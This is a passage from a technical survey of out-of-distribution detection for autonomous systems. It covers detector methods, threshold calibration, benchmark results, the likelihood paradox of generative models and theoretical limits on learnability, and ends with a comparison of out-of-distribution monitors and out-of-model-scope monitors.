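where x′_k is the *k*-th reconstruction. The error should be small for familiar images and larger for images of a kind that the autoencoder never learned to rebuild.

However, autoencoders also reconstruct fine detail poorly in ordinary images, and much of this detail may not affect the main network's output. Koutsoukos therefore multiplies the error by a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the image affects that output. A poorly reconstructed cloud then adds less to the score than a poorly reconstructed obstacle, provided that the main network relies on the right parts of the image. *Deep support vector data description* instead trains a network to map familiar images close to a fixed centre *c* and scores a new image by its distance from *c*. This takes only one pass through the network and no reconstruction.

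Other generative models estimate the probability density p(x) and use −log p(x) as the score. This fails in the way Zhang and Wischik described, because smooth, simple images can have a higher density than ordinary training images. Researchers have tried several corrections, and a review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), cites two of them. One compares the density with that of a second model. The other offsets the advantage of simple images by adjusting for image complexity, which can be estimated from the number of bits in a compressed copy. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 methods, left out generative detectors because nobody had yet shown that they worked at the scale of ImageNet.

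### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. The networks should agree where the data determined the answer and may disagree elsewhere. A common score measures this disagreement by subtracting the networks' average entropy from the entropy of their average prediction:

s(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m),

where p_m is the prediction of the *m*-th of M networks, p̄ is their average and H is the entropy, −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

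Suppose two networks each assign a probability of 0.5 to "car" and 0.5 to "cyclist". Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the score is zero because both make the same uncertain prediction. If one network predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), but the score is 0.37. A detector that used only the average could not distinguish a blurry shape on which the networks agree from an object on which they disagree. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that requires less computation, runs one network several times with different neurons randomly switched off.

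### Comparing images with text

CLIP is a model trained on captioned pictures to place matching images and texts close together. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift towards detectors that use this link between images and language. With these detectors, an engineer can describe the familiar classes in words instead of training a classifier on them.

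The detector MCM computes the similarity c_i between an image and the name of each familiar class, applies a softmax to the similarities and uses the largest result:

s(x) = max_i exp(c_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(c_j/τ),

where τ is a temperature. A low value triggers the alarm. NegLabel adds *negative labels*, words that name things outside the familiar classes, and computes the share of the total that belongs to the familiar ones.

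MCM and NegLabel can give very different results for the horse and cart that a car's classifier had no label for. Suppose the similarities are 0.26 for "car", 0.25 for "cyclist" and 0.24 for "pedestrian", and τ is 0.01. MCM's score is then 0.67, a moderate match for "car". If the negative labels include "carriage" with a similarity of 0.30, the familiar classes' share falls to 0.03 and NegLabel raises an alarm. This improvement depends on the list containing a word that fits the unfamiliar object. A large list like NegLabel's makes that more likely, but few words describe a partly inflated tarpaulin or a lens flare.

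### Setting a threshold without unfamiliar data

An engineer usually has plenty of familiar data but no representative sample of unfamiliar data, so the usual solution is to choose the false alarm rate. The engineer runs the detector on familiar inputs held out of training and sets the threshold so that, say, 5 percent of the scores lie above it. With 1,000 held-out scores, the threshold is the 950th smallest.

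A *conformal p-value* states the same comparison for a single input. If the held-out scores are α₁, …, α_n and the new input scores α, then

p = (number of held-out scores with α_i ≥ α) / n.

A p-value of 0.02 means that only 2 percent of the held-out inputs looked at least as strange as the new one. Adding 1 to both the count of those inputs and the total, *n*, guarantees that an alarm at p ≤ 0.05 goes off for at most 5 percent of familiar inputs on average, provided the new and held-out inputs are exchangeable.

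This procedure does not determine recall. A detector that assigned random scores would also have a false alarm rate of 5 percent, but it would catch only 5 percent of unfamiliar inputs. To estimate recall, engineers need examples of unfamiliar inputs, and the estimate applies only to inputs like those examples.

The false alarm rate can also be misleading if the held-out data are too similar to the training data. Dario and colleagues set the limits of their runway OOD monitor by fitting a distribution to each of four image properties, using only the training images, and give 1 percent as an example cut-off. If each property's limits excluded 1 percent of familiar images, at most 4 percent would fail at least one of the four checks, but the monitor rejected 19 percent of the ordinary test images. Some of those images lay outside the landing cone, and the fitted distributions may have been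 inaccurate, but the small number of training runways probably contributed too. Calibrating on runways held out of training would have given a more realistic estimate of the false alarm rate.

Benchmarks can avoid this problem because they already include unfamiliar images. Many detectors have further settings, such as the number of neighbours or the temperature, and Zhang and colleagues report that earlier papers often tuned these on the test images themselves. Their benchmark supplies separate unfamiliar images for tuning, such as 1,763 photographs for the ImageNet tests. A team building a car would need a substitute, such as corrupted copies of its own images, and the settings it chose might not suit what the car later encountered.

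The choice of metric matters for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues report the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody can set without unfamiliar data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead uses the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, which an engineer can set in advance.

### Detection over time

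False alarms add up quickly at camera frame rates, so control loops need a way to pool evidence across measurements. In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos developed a method that combines p-values in a *martingale*, which works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the inputs are familiar.

For a fixed number ε between 0 and 1, each p-value multiplies the gambler's money by ε p^(ε−1). With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. If the p-values are uniformly distributed, as they should be for familiar inputs, the average factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. Small p-values arriving one after another make the money grow quickly. Since nobody knows the best ε in advance, the method averages over all of them:

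M = ∫₀¹ ∏_{k=1}^{N} ε p_k^(ε−1) dε.

Ten p-values of 0.5 give M ≈ 0.2, and ten of 0.05 give M ≈ 2,100. If the p-values are independent and uniform, M averages 1, so it exceeds 20 at most 5 percent of the time.

Koutsoukos explains that a martingale over a whole drive would keep growing even on familiar roads, because consecutive camera frames are correlated. The version with the variational autoencoder therefore takes all *N* p-values from reconstructions of a single frame. Koutsoukos treats these p-values as independent, which is questionable because the monitor compares every reconstruction with the same frame. A familiar but finely detailed frame could produce ten small p-values at once. The version based on distance from a centre has only one p-value per frame and multiplies those from a short sliding window. It requires the frames in the window to differ mainly by random noise, which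 is plausible only if the camera captures frames much faster than the scene changes.

To avoid reacting to a brief spike, the autoencoder version adds a *cumulative-sum test*:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + M_{t−1} − δ), starting from S₁ = 0.

The alarm goes off when the sum S exceeds a threshold τ, and S then resets to zero. Suppose δ = 5 and τ = 30, and M is normally about 1. A single value of 20 raises S to 15, and it then falls to 11, 7, 3 and 0 without an alarm. Three values of 20 in a row raise it to 15, 30 and 45, which triggers the alarm. However, a single extreme value can still trigger it, since one frame with M = 2,100 crosses the threshold immediately.

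Pooling evidence from several frames takes time. Koutsoukos describes a simulated car that approaches a stopped vehicle from about 100 metres at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour. A network estimates the distance from camera images 20 times a second. The network and the monitors learned from images with little or no rain, so heavy rain would be unfamiliar. A ten-frame window lasts half a second, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres. A longer window would gather more evidence but leave less distance for braking.

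Koutsoukos tested a combination of both models on real images. The training images showed aeroplanes and ground vehicles at an airport, and people were the unknown class. The AUROC was about 0.85 on 3,249 test images of known classes and 1,135 containing people. This means the detector would score a random image containing a person as less unusual than a random image of the known classes about 15 percent of the time.

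### Object detectors, lidar and learned policies

Image classifiers give one answer per image, but a car's object detector may return twenty boxes, each with its own class and confidence. If a monitor scores every box, false alarms accumulate. With a 5 percent false alarm rate per box and independent errors, a frame with twenty familiar objects has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. More seriously, the detector may treat an unfamiliar object as background and produce no box for the monitor to score.

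Dario and colleagues found very few OOD methods designed for object detection. One of them, VOS, generates artificial outliers in feature space during training and trains the network to separate them from familiar objects. SAFE looks for anomalies in features extracted from the object detector itself. Other methods adapt monitors designed for classifiers. Dario and colleagues did this by placing boxes around the last-layer outputs of their runway detector.

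Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a set of points in space. These points have no direct equivalent of brightness or saturation, but detectors can still use feature distances and reconstruction errors. The number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance, so a pedestrian twice as far away returns about a quarter as many. A sparse cluster may be a familiar object far away or a strange one nearby, so a detector has to compare objects at similar ranges.

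A network that estimates a continuous quantity, such as distance, has no softmax probabilities. For these networks, Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest building one set of boxes for all the data. Methods that work on photographs may not transfer to other inputs. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials. On one suite of shifted data, the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors averaged within about 0.05 of chance.

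A policy trained by reinforcement learning learns actions from rewards, so there are no correct labels to compare with. A robot facing a familiar pillar may give equal probability to passing on the left and on the right because both are safe. A softmax detector would wrongly score this input as unfamiliar. The set of familiar states is also harder to define, because the policy collected its own training data and may have visited some states only early in training, when it was acting almost at random.

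One alternative is to monitor how the world responds. Engineers fit a model f that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and use the prediction error

e_t = ‖x_{t+1} − f(x_t, a_t)‖

as the score. This approach could reveal the drone's worn actuators. The error is available only after the action has taken effect, so the method can't prevent the first bad step.

### Near and far semantic shift

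The OpenOOD benchmark tests whether a detector gives images from other datasets higher scores than test images from the dataset the classifier was trained on. It divides the other datasets into *near-OOD* and *far-OOD*. For CIFAR-10, the near sets show other everyday objects, and the far sets contain digits, textures and scenes. According to *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's original version, near sets differ from the training dataset only in meaning, while far sets also differ clearly in style. A detector can therefore do well on the far sets partly by detecting the difference in style.

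ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which made it hard to decide which new classes counted as near. Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by how well detectors had performed on them. They labeled the harder datasets near-OOD, so it is no surprise that near-OOD detection is harder than far-OOD detection on ImageNet.

An alarm counts as correct only if the image came from another dataset. The ImageNet test uses 45,000 familiar images, and the standard network misclassifies about 24 percent of them. An alarm on any of these roughly 10,700 errors counts as false. Other benchmarks count model errors instead.

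The table gives AUROC in percent. The results for boxes and SCALE come from Yahiaoui and colleagues, and the rest from Zhang and colleagues. Both groups used ResNets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
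| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Boxes (class-weighted count) | 90.7 | 94.5 | 78.6 | 95.1 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| SCALE | 84.8 | 86.4 | 81.4 | 96.5 |

No method does best on every test. ASH is the weakest of the eight on CIFAR-10 but among the best on ImageNet. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the energy score beats the softmax score by four points on far out-of-distribution images but is no better on near ones.

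Even the detectors that do best on near-OOD images would raise many false alarms. On ImageNet, SCALE has to reject 60 percent of familiar images to catch 95 percent of near-OOD images, and 17 percent to catch the same share of far-OOD images. The softmax score has to reject 66 and 51 percent, respectively. Detection may be easier in runway or road scenes than with ImageNet's thousand classes, but engineers would have to show this for their own system.

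The ranking also depends on the network. When Yahiaoui and colleagues replaced the ResNet with ViT-B/16, a transformer, ASH's far-OOD score fell from 95.7 to 51.6 percent, while the ordinary Mahalanobis detector's rose from 74.3 to 92.6 percent. A team that updates its perception network therefore has to test its monitor again, even if the monitor's code hasn't changed.

Changes to training can also improve detection. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues obtained their best near-OOD result on ImageNet, 82.2 percent, by combining ASH with a network trained on randomly altered images. The best near-OOD result that Yahiaoui and colleagues report in 2026 is 83.0 percent, for boxes on another transformer. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests slow progress on this test. *Outlier exposure*, which includes unfamiliar images in training, gave the best near-OOD score on CIFAR-100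 in the 2023 comparison, at 88.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training outliers and one of the test sets. Several methods without outlier data did better than outlier exposure on far-OOD images.

Large pretrained models have improved some results. In the 2023 tests, CLIP did much better than an ordinary classifier on far-OOD images but had no clear advantage on near-OOD ones. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, considered the conventional benchmarks saturated and built three harder ones. ImageNet-X tests difficult changes in meaning, ImageNet-FS-X adds changes in appearance, and Wilds-FS-X applies both to real-world datasets. All three were difficult for recent CLIP-based detectors, to varying degrees, and no detector was consistently best.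 *MOOD* similarly reports that in image classification, AUROC is commonly above 0.85, particularly for far-OOD images, but no detector dominates.

These benchmarks don't cover deliberate attacks. Ferreira and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to fool general-purpose monitors, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that attackers can easily defeat existing detectors.

### Covariate shift

Benchmarks differ in how they score an alarm on a foggy photograph of a familiar object. Some count it as a success because the image looks different from the training data, while others count it as a false alarm because the object belongs to a known class. The same detector could therefore score well on one benchmark and badly on another.

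*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) treats altered images as targets to detect. On ImageNet, post-hoc detectors were close to chance when the change was small, and most reached an AUROC of about 74 to 76 percent when it was larger. A gradual shift, such as dirt slowly building up on a lens, could therefore go unnoticed for some time.

*Full-spectrum* tests add altered images to the familiar set. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used noisy and blurred photographs, artistic renderings and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points, and that of the softmax score fell from 76.0 to 60.8 percent. Training on randomly altered images helped some detectors considerably, raising SHE's near-OOD AUROC from 61.2 to 69.7 percent. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution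 Detection* (2026) reports that ASH did best on the same kind of test among the methods that reshape activations.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a harsher version in which all the familiar images are altered and the unfamiliar ones are ordinary photographs. A detector that mainly reacts to style will tend to reject the familiar images instead of the unfamiliar ones. Energy scored 59.4 percent and MCM 66.3 percent, while the paper's own method, which checks whether the components of an object fit together, scored 79.6 percent.

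These results show that common detectors neither reliably flag changes in appearance nor consistently ignore them. Whether a detector should flag a change depends on whether the vehicle's perception model still works in the altered conditions, which none of these tests measures.

### Computing cost and latency

A monitor on a vehicle has to produce its score before the controller acts on the network's output. Logit-based scores add almost no computation to what the network already does. Zhang and colleagues timed detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images and found that some, including nearest neighbours and ASH, took orders of magnitude longer than the fastest. These timings are a rough guide at best for a car, which has to process frames as they arrive and can't wait to fill a batch. At 30 frames a second, it has 33 milliseconds per frame for perception, monitoring and everything else.

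Running an ensemble of five networks takes about five times the computation of running one, although engineers can run them in parallel if the vehicle has the hardware. According to Koutsoukos, the autoencoder monitor takes about as much computation as the perception or control network it monitors. The version based on distance from a centre takes less because it generates no reconstructions.

The detectors differ even more in memory use. A nearest-neighbour detector that kept 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, at four bytes per number, would need about 10 gigabytes. The Mahalanobis detector would need about 25 megabytes for its 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix. Engineers can shrink the nearest-neighbour store by keeping only a sample of the training images, though the sample may miss rare ones.

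Some newer methods adapt to the incoming data while the system runs. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) warns that updating a network's parameters during operation adds latency and can reduce its accuracy on familiar classes when conditions keep changing. Its method leaves the network fixed and adjusts only the detection rule, using recent unlabelled inputs and a small memory.

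## What a detector's score measures

Many of the detectors in those benchmarks take their score from a classifier that was built for a different task, telling known classes apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that such a score can't reliably indicate whether an input came from another distribution, and that a better formula won't fix this. Their argument runs as follows:

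1. Training rewards a classifier only for separating the classes on its list, so its features may omit whatever else distinguishes one object from another.
2. A feature-based score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. An unfamiliar object can have much the same features as a familiar one, and its distance is then small.
3. A logit-based score measures how uncertain the classifier is about which known label applies. A familiar image can fit two labels, and an unfamiliar one can fit a single label very well.
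4. The network computes its logits from its features, so a logit-based score can't recover a difference that the features omit.
5. A classifier trained only on familiar classes therefore leaves errors that no scoring rule can remove.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small network they trained to tell CIFAR-10 cars from trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. The pixels contain the difference between a dog and a truck, but separating cars from trucks doesn't require it.

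The argument combines two difficulties. The features may have lost the relevant information, which richer features could restore. The designer also doesn't know which differences will matter, and richer features alone can't solve that problem.

### Distance between features

To show how features can overlap, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95 percent of test images correctly. When they then showed it dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance. This is an extreme case, because a network trained on only these three classes can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without using any of the details that separate cats from dogs.

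Li and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The unfamiliar images came from three collections: ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the 1,000 classes), Textures and iNaturalist (plants and animals). For each pairing of network and collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on features labelled as familiar or unfamiliar, then tested it on features it had not seen. Even with these labels, which a real detector never gets, the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder collections. They call the remaining error (1 minus the oracle's AUROC) irreducible for any feature-based method. That is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might separate more. They themselves describe the oracle as a proxy for the best possible performance.

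The ordinary Mahalanobis detector did considerably worse than the oracle, and much of the gap came from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which features vary most, then kept whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the best AUROC on the unfamiliar images being tested. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

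A simplified calculation shows why extra directions make unfamiliar objects harder to detect. If an unfamiliar object deviates by four standard deviations in one direction, it adds 4² = 16 to the Mahalanobis score. With 512 independent, bell-shaped features, scores for familiar objects have a standard deviation of 32, so an extra 16 is hard to notice. With 32 such features, the standard deviation is 8, so the same increase is two standard deviations and easier to notice.

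An engineer can't select the useful directions in advance, because they depend on the unfamiliar data. For one transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which combines features with logits, are designed to discount irrelevant directions using familiar data alone. With the transformers, they performed little or no better than the ordinary Mahalanobis detector on ImageNet-OOD.

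### Uncertainty about the label

Ambiguity in ordinary images is also a problem for logit-based scores. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a monitor. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and confirmed that networks were much less certain about them. When they compared only these images with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6.

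A detector can also make the opposite error, accepting an unfamiliar image because it happens to fit a known label. The networks were as confident about striped patterns from the Textures collection as about ImageNet photographs, so the detectors did about as well as chance at telling the two apart. Across 14 networks and the three unfamiliar collections, a softmax threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5 percent of unfamiliar ones.

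Text classifiers can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on sentences from image captions, a source absent from its training data. At the same threshold, the logit-based scores accepted 95 to 96 percent of these sentences, compared with 95 percent for a random score.

### Ensembles, outliers and an extra class

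Combining feature distance with label uncertainty would help if the two failed on different images. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis and softmax scores together. The sum worked better for some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on the other two collections.

Disagreement within an ensemble reflects uncertainty about the right parameters. Training on more data of the familiar kind reduces this uncertainty, and unlimited data would eliminate it, although unfamiliar objects would still exist. Li and colleagues tested this with a statistical approximation that plays a similar role to an ensemble, modelling uncertainty in the last layer of a network that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single network. The result may understate what a real ensemble can do, because separately trained networks can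 also differ in their earlier layers.

Outlier exposure trains a network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when given images from a chosen outlier set. In tests on CIFAR-10, this improved detection of most new kinds of image, but not of handwritten digits. It also made the network more than 10 percent less accurate on altered or differently sourced images of the classes it was trained on. A car using such a network might flag more unfamiliar objects but also misclassify more familiar ones in fog.

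Another option is to add a class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

### Why generative models favour simple images

A generative model doesn't depend on a classifier's features, but its densities can also mislead, as when the CIFAR-10 model assigned higher densities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, measured this reversal with Glow, a normalizing flow, which can compute an image's density exactly. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, the negative log density divided by the number of pixel values, so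 a lower number means a higher density.

| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

The model assigned the unfamiliar images a higher probability density in both cases. For CIFAR-10, the gap of 1.075 bits per pixel value, over 3,072 values, comes to about 3,300 bits per image, so the densities differ by a factor of roughly 2 to the power of 3,300. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. It was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. It did not occur in the other direction, when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 images.

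This result is strange because a model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate house numbers. This happens because a region of high density still produces almost no samples if its volume is small enough. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that simple images lie in such regions because they can vary in fewer ways. This would also explain why the reversal occurs only when the unfamiliar images are the simpler ones.

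Researchers disagree on whether the model or the test is at fault. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) blames the test and proposes checking whether an input belongs to the model's typical set, the region that contains nearly all of its samples. In practice, this means rejecting images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. The method detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases.

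Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the reversal to modelling error. They assume that house numbers have zero density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, since nobody would expect to draw one from it even with infinitely many samples. They admit that nobody can test this assumption, but they show that a very small modelling error would be enough to cause the reversal. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones. A model that wrongly gives the unfamiliar images a total probability of 1 percent, spread evenly, assigns each of them 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 it assigns each familiar image. Its average log-likelihood on familiar images is only 0.01 below that of a perfect model. With 100 unfamiliar images, a total probability of 0.01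 percent is enough, and the difference shrinks to 0.0001, which would be hard to notice in ordinary training.

This account also explains why the typicality test can work. If a model wrongly assigns very high likelihoods to simple images, rejecting images with unusually high likelihoods compensates for the mistake.

It remains unclear why the errors favour simple images so consistently. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* found that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels that are not specific to the training images. That would favour smooth images, in which neighbouring pixels are easy to predict. But *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) found the same preference in very different kinds of network, even when they were trained on a single sample, and left the cause as an open question.

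Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tries to correct the problem by perturbing an image more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar images. This restores the expected order of likelihoods. The method works even if the flow receives meaningless noise instead of the image, which suggests that much of the useful information comes from the comparison with stored images.

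A perfect density model would still not be the best detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by their true density under the familiar distribution gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data badly but gives 0.92, because it ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie. The perfect model does worse because it also assigns a low density to inputs around −2, where unfamiliar data rarely fall.

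Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in the features of a ResNet-50. Replacing the measured covariance with progressively cruder approximations made the model fit familiar features worse but detect ImageNet-OOD better. They also tested the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, which detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on Textures. After they added noise to the textures, it often reconstructed them accurately, though it had never trained on them. A small reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that an image is familiar, which matters for monitors based on autoencoders.

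### What the learnability theorems rule out

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that practically any score that reduces an input to one number, whether or not it comes from a classifier, does no better than chance on some unfamiliar distributions. This is true even if the designer knows the familiar distribution exactly. In their example, familiar points form a round, bell-shaped cloud, and each point's score is its density in that cloud. Moving every point onto a diagonal line, while keeping its distance from the centre, produces a very different distribution. The scores don't change, because the density depends only on that distance. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that the main corrections to likelihood scores still rely on one or a few such summary numbers.

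Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. The algorithm must produce a classifier that sorts familiar inputs into their classes and puts everything else in an extra class. Detection is learnable if, as examples accumulate, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible for the type of classifier it uses. The same algorithm must do this at a guaranteed rate for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

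No algorithm can meet this standard if the theory allows every possible pair of distributions, partly because the two distributions can overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and unfamiliar ones between 1 and 3, so that half of each lie between 1 and 2. If 10 percent of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting everything in the shared region misclassifies 5 percent of inputs, while rejecting everything there misclassifies 45 percent. If 90 percent are unfamiliar, the figures are reversed. The better rule therefore depends on how common unfamiliar inputs will be, which the algorithm can't infer from familiar examples.

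Detection can be unlearnable even when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap. For fully connected networks, including those that use softmax or energy scores, Fang and colleagues proved that detection across all such pairs of distributions is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since a CIFAR-10 image can take 256 to the power of 3,072 values. But the positive result for finite inputs assumes a large enough network and training data that grow without limit, so it gives little assurance that a realistic training set is enough.

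Detection is more feasible if the possible distributions are restricted. In far-OOD detection, where a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is guaranteed, a nearest-neighbour detector can succeed under mild conditions. Near-OOD detection is harder because the distributions may overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave open whether it is feasible. They conclude that engineers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extended the theory to common evaluation metrics and again found both impossibility results and practical cases where those results may not apply.

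These theorems concern guarantees over whole families of distributions, so they don't show that a particular detector will fail on a particular road. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* also considers a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, which roughly means that the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under this standard.

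### How far the replies go

The same paper observes that OOD detection works reasonably well in practice, and many benchmark scores support this. Li and colleagues accept that detectors sometimes achieve reasonable results. They show that a classifier's features need not separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but they don't show how often the features fail to do so. A high score is good evidence that the features separate the two for the images in that benchmark.

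Poor scores can also be misleading. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector that scored an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, when tested on memos as an unfamiliar type of document. The memos had been in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check of 24 standard pairs of image datasets flagged only one, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of that pair, so this mistake doesn't seem to explain the usual benchmark results.

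The corrected tests support Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained with labelled unfamiliar examples achieved an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector trained without them matched it. The gap varied greatly. For the memos, the best detector scored 0.937 and the classifier 0.985. When the unfamiliar class was newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the classifier 0.882. A good benchmark result is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will handle the next kind of unfamiliar input.

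Broad pretraining addresses the loss of information, because a network trained on more varied images learns more features. Li and colleagues agree that it generally improves detection. Among the 54 networks they compared, those with higher ImageNet accuracy usually detected unfamiliar images better, although the relationship became less regular above about 75 percent accuracy. Some of the largest gains came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images were taken. Pretraining on similar images is useful in practice, since a car's detector pretrained on horses and carts could be better at detecting one on the road. But these gains don't show how well the detector would handle something that was missing from the pretraining data too.

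Substantial errors also remained with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on images from the internet. The oracle still had an error of more than 5 percent on ImageNet-OOD. Pretraining had supplied most of the necessary information, but the best practical detector did clearly worse than the oracle, largely because it had no way to tell which features were relevant.

Tailoring a detector to expected shifts is the most effective of the three replies because it supplies that missing knowledge. The likelihood ratio that Zhang and Wischik recommend works this way, though Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out that it is optimal only if the designer has specified the unfamiliar distribution correctly. Training examples can also supply the knowledge. *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* acknowledges that familiar and unfamiliar objects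 may have indistinguishable features, and reports that training on real or generated negative examples can reduce the problem.

The experiment with keyboards and porcupines shows how narrow this protection can be. Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic to obtain representative examples of unfamiliar inputs in many applications, such as autonomous driving, where these inputs are certain to occur but differ each time. A team can collect images of fog and dirty lenses, tune a detector to them and measure how well it does. If the car then meets an object that nobody thought to include, detection depends on whether the features happen to capture how that object differs from familiar ones.

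## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would still miss some of the model's errors, because models get some familiar inputs wrong too. It would also reject inputs that the model could have handled. Several groups have measured how often these two problems occur, and some have built monitors that try to predict errors directly.

### Two targets for a monitor

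Guérin and colleagues treat a monitor as a function that returns 1 to reject an input and 0 to accept it. A perfect OOD monitor would be

m*(x) = 0 if x ∈ D_ID, and 1 otherwise,

where D_ID is the in-distribution region. For a model f, a perfect out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor would be

m*_f(x) = 0 if x ∈ D_f, and 1 otherwise,

where D_f is the model scope, the set of inputs on which f is correct. OMS detection is the task of imitating m*_f.

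A perfect OOD monitor raises a needless alarm whenever the model is right about an unfamiliar input, though the model can't be right about an object of a new class. The monitor also misses any error the model makes on a familiar input, and such errors can occur whatever kind of unfamiliar inputs the model faces.

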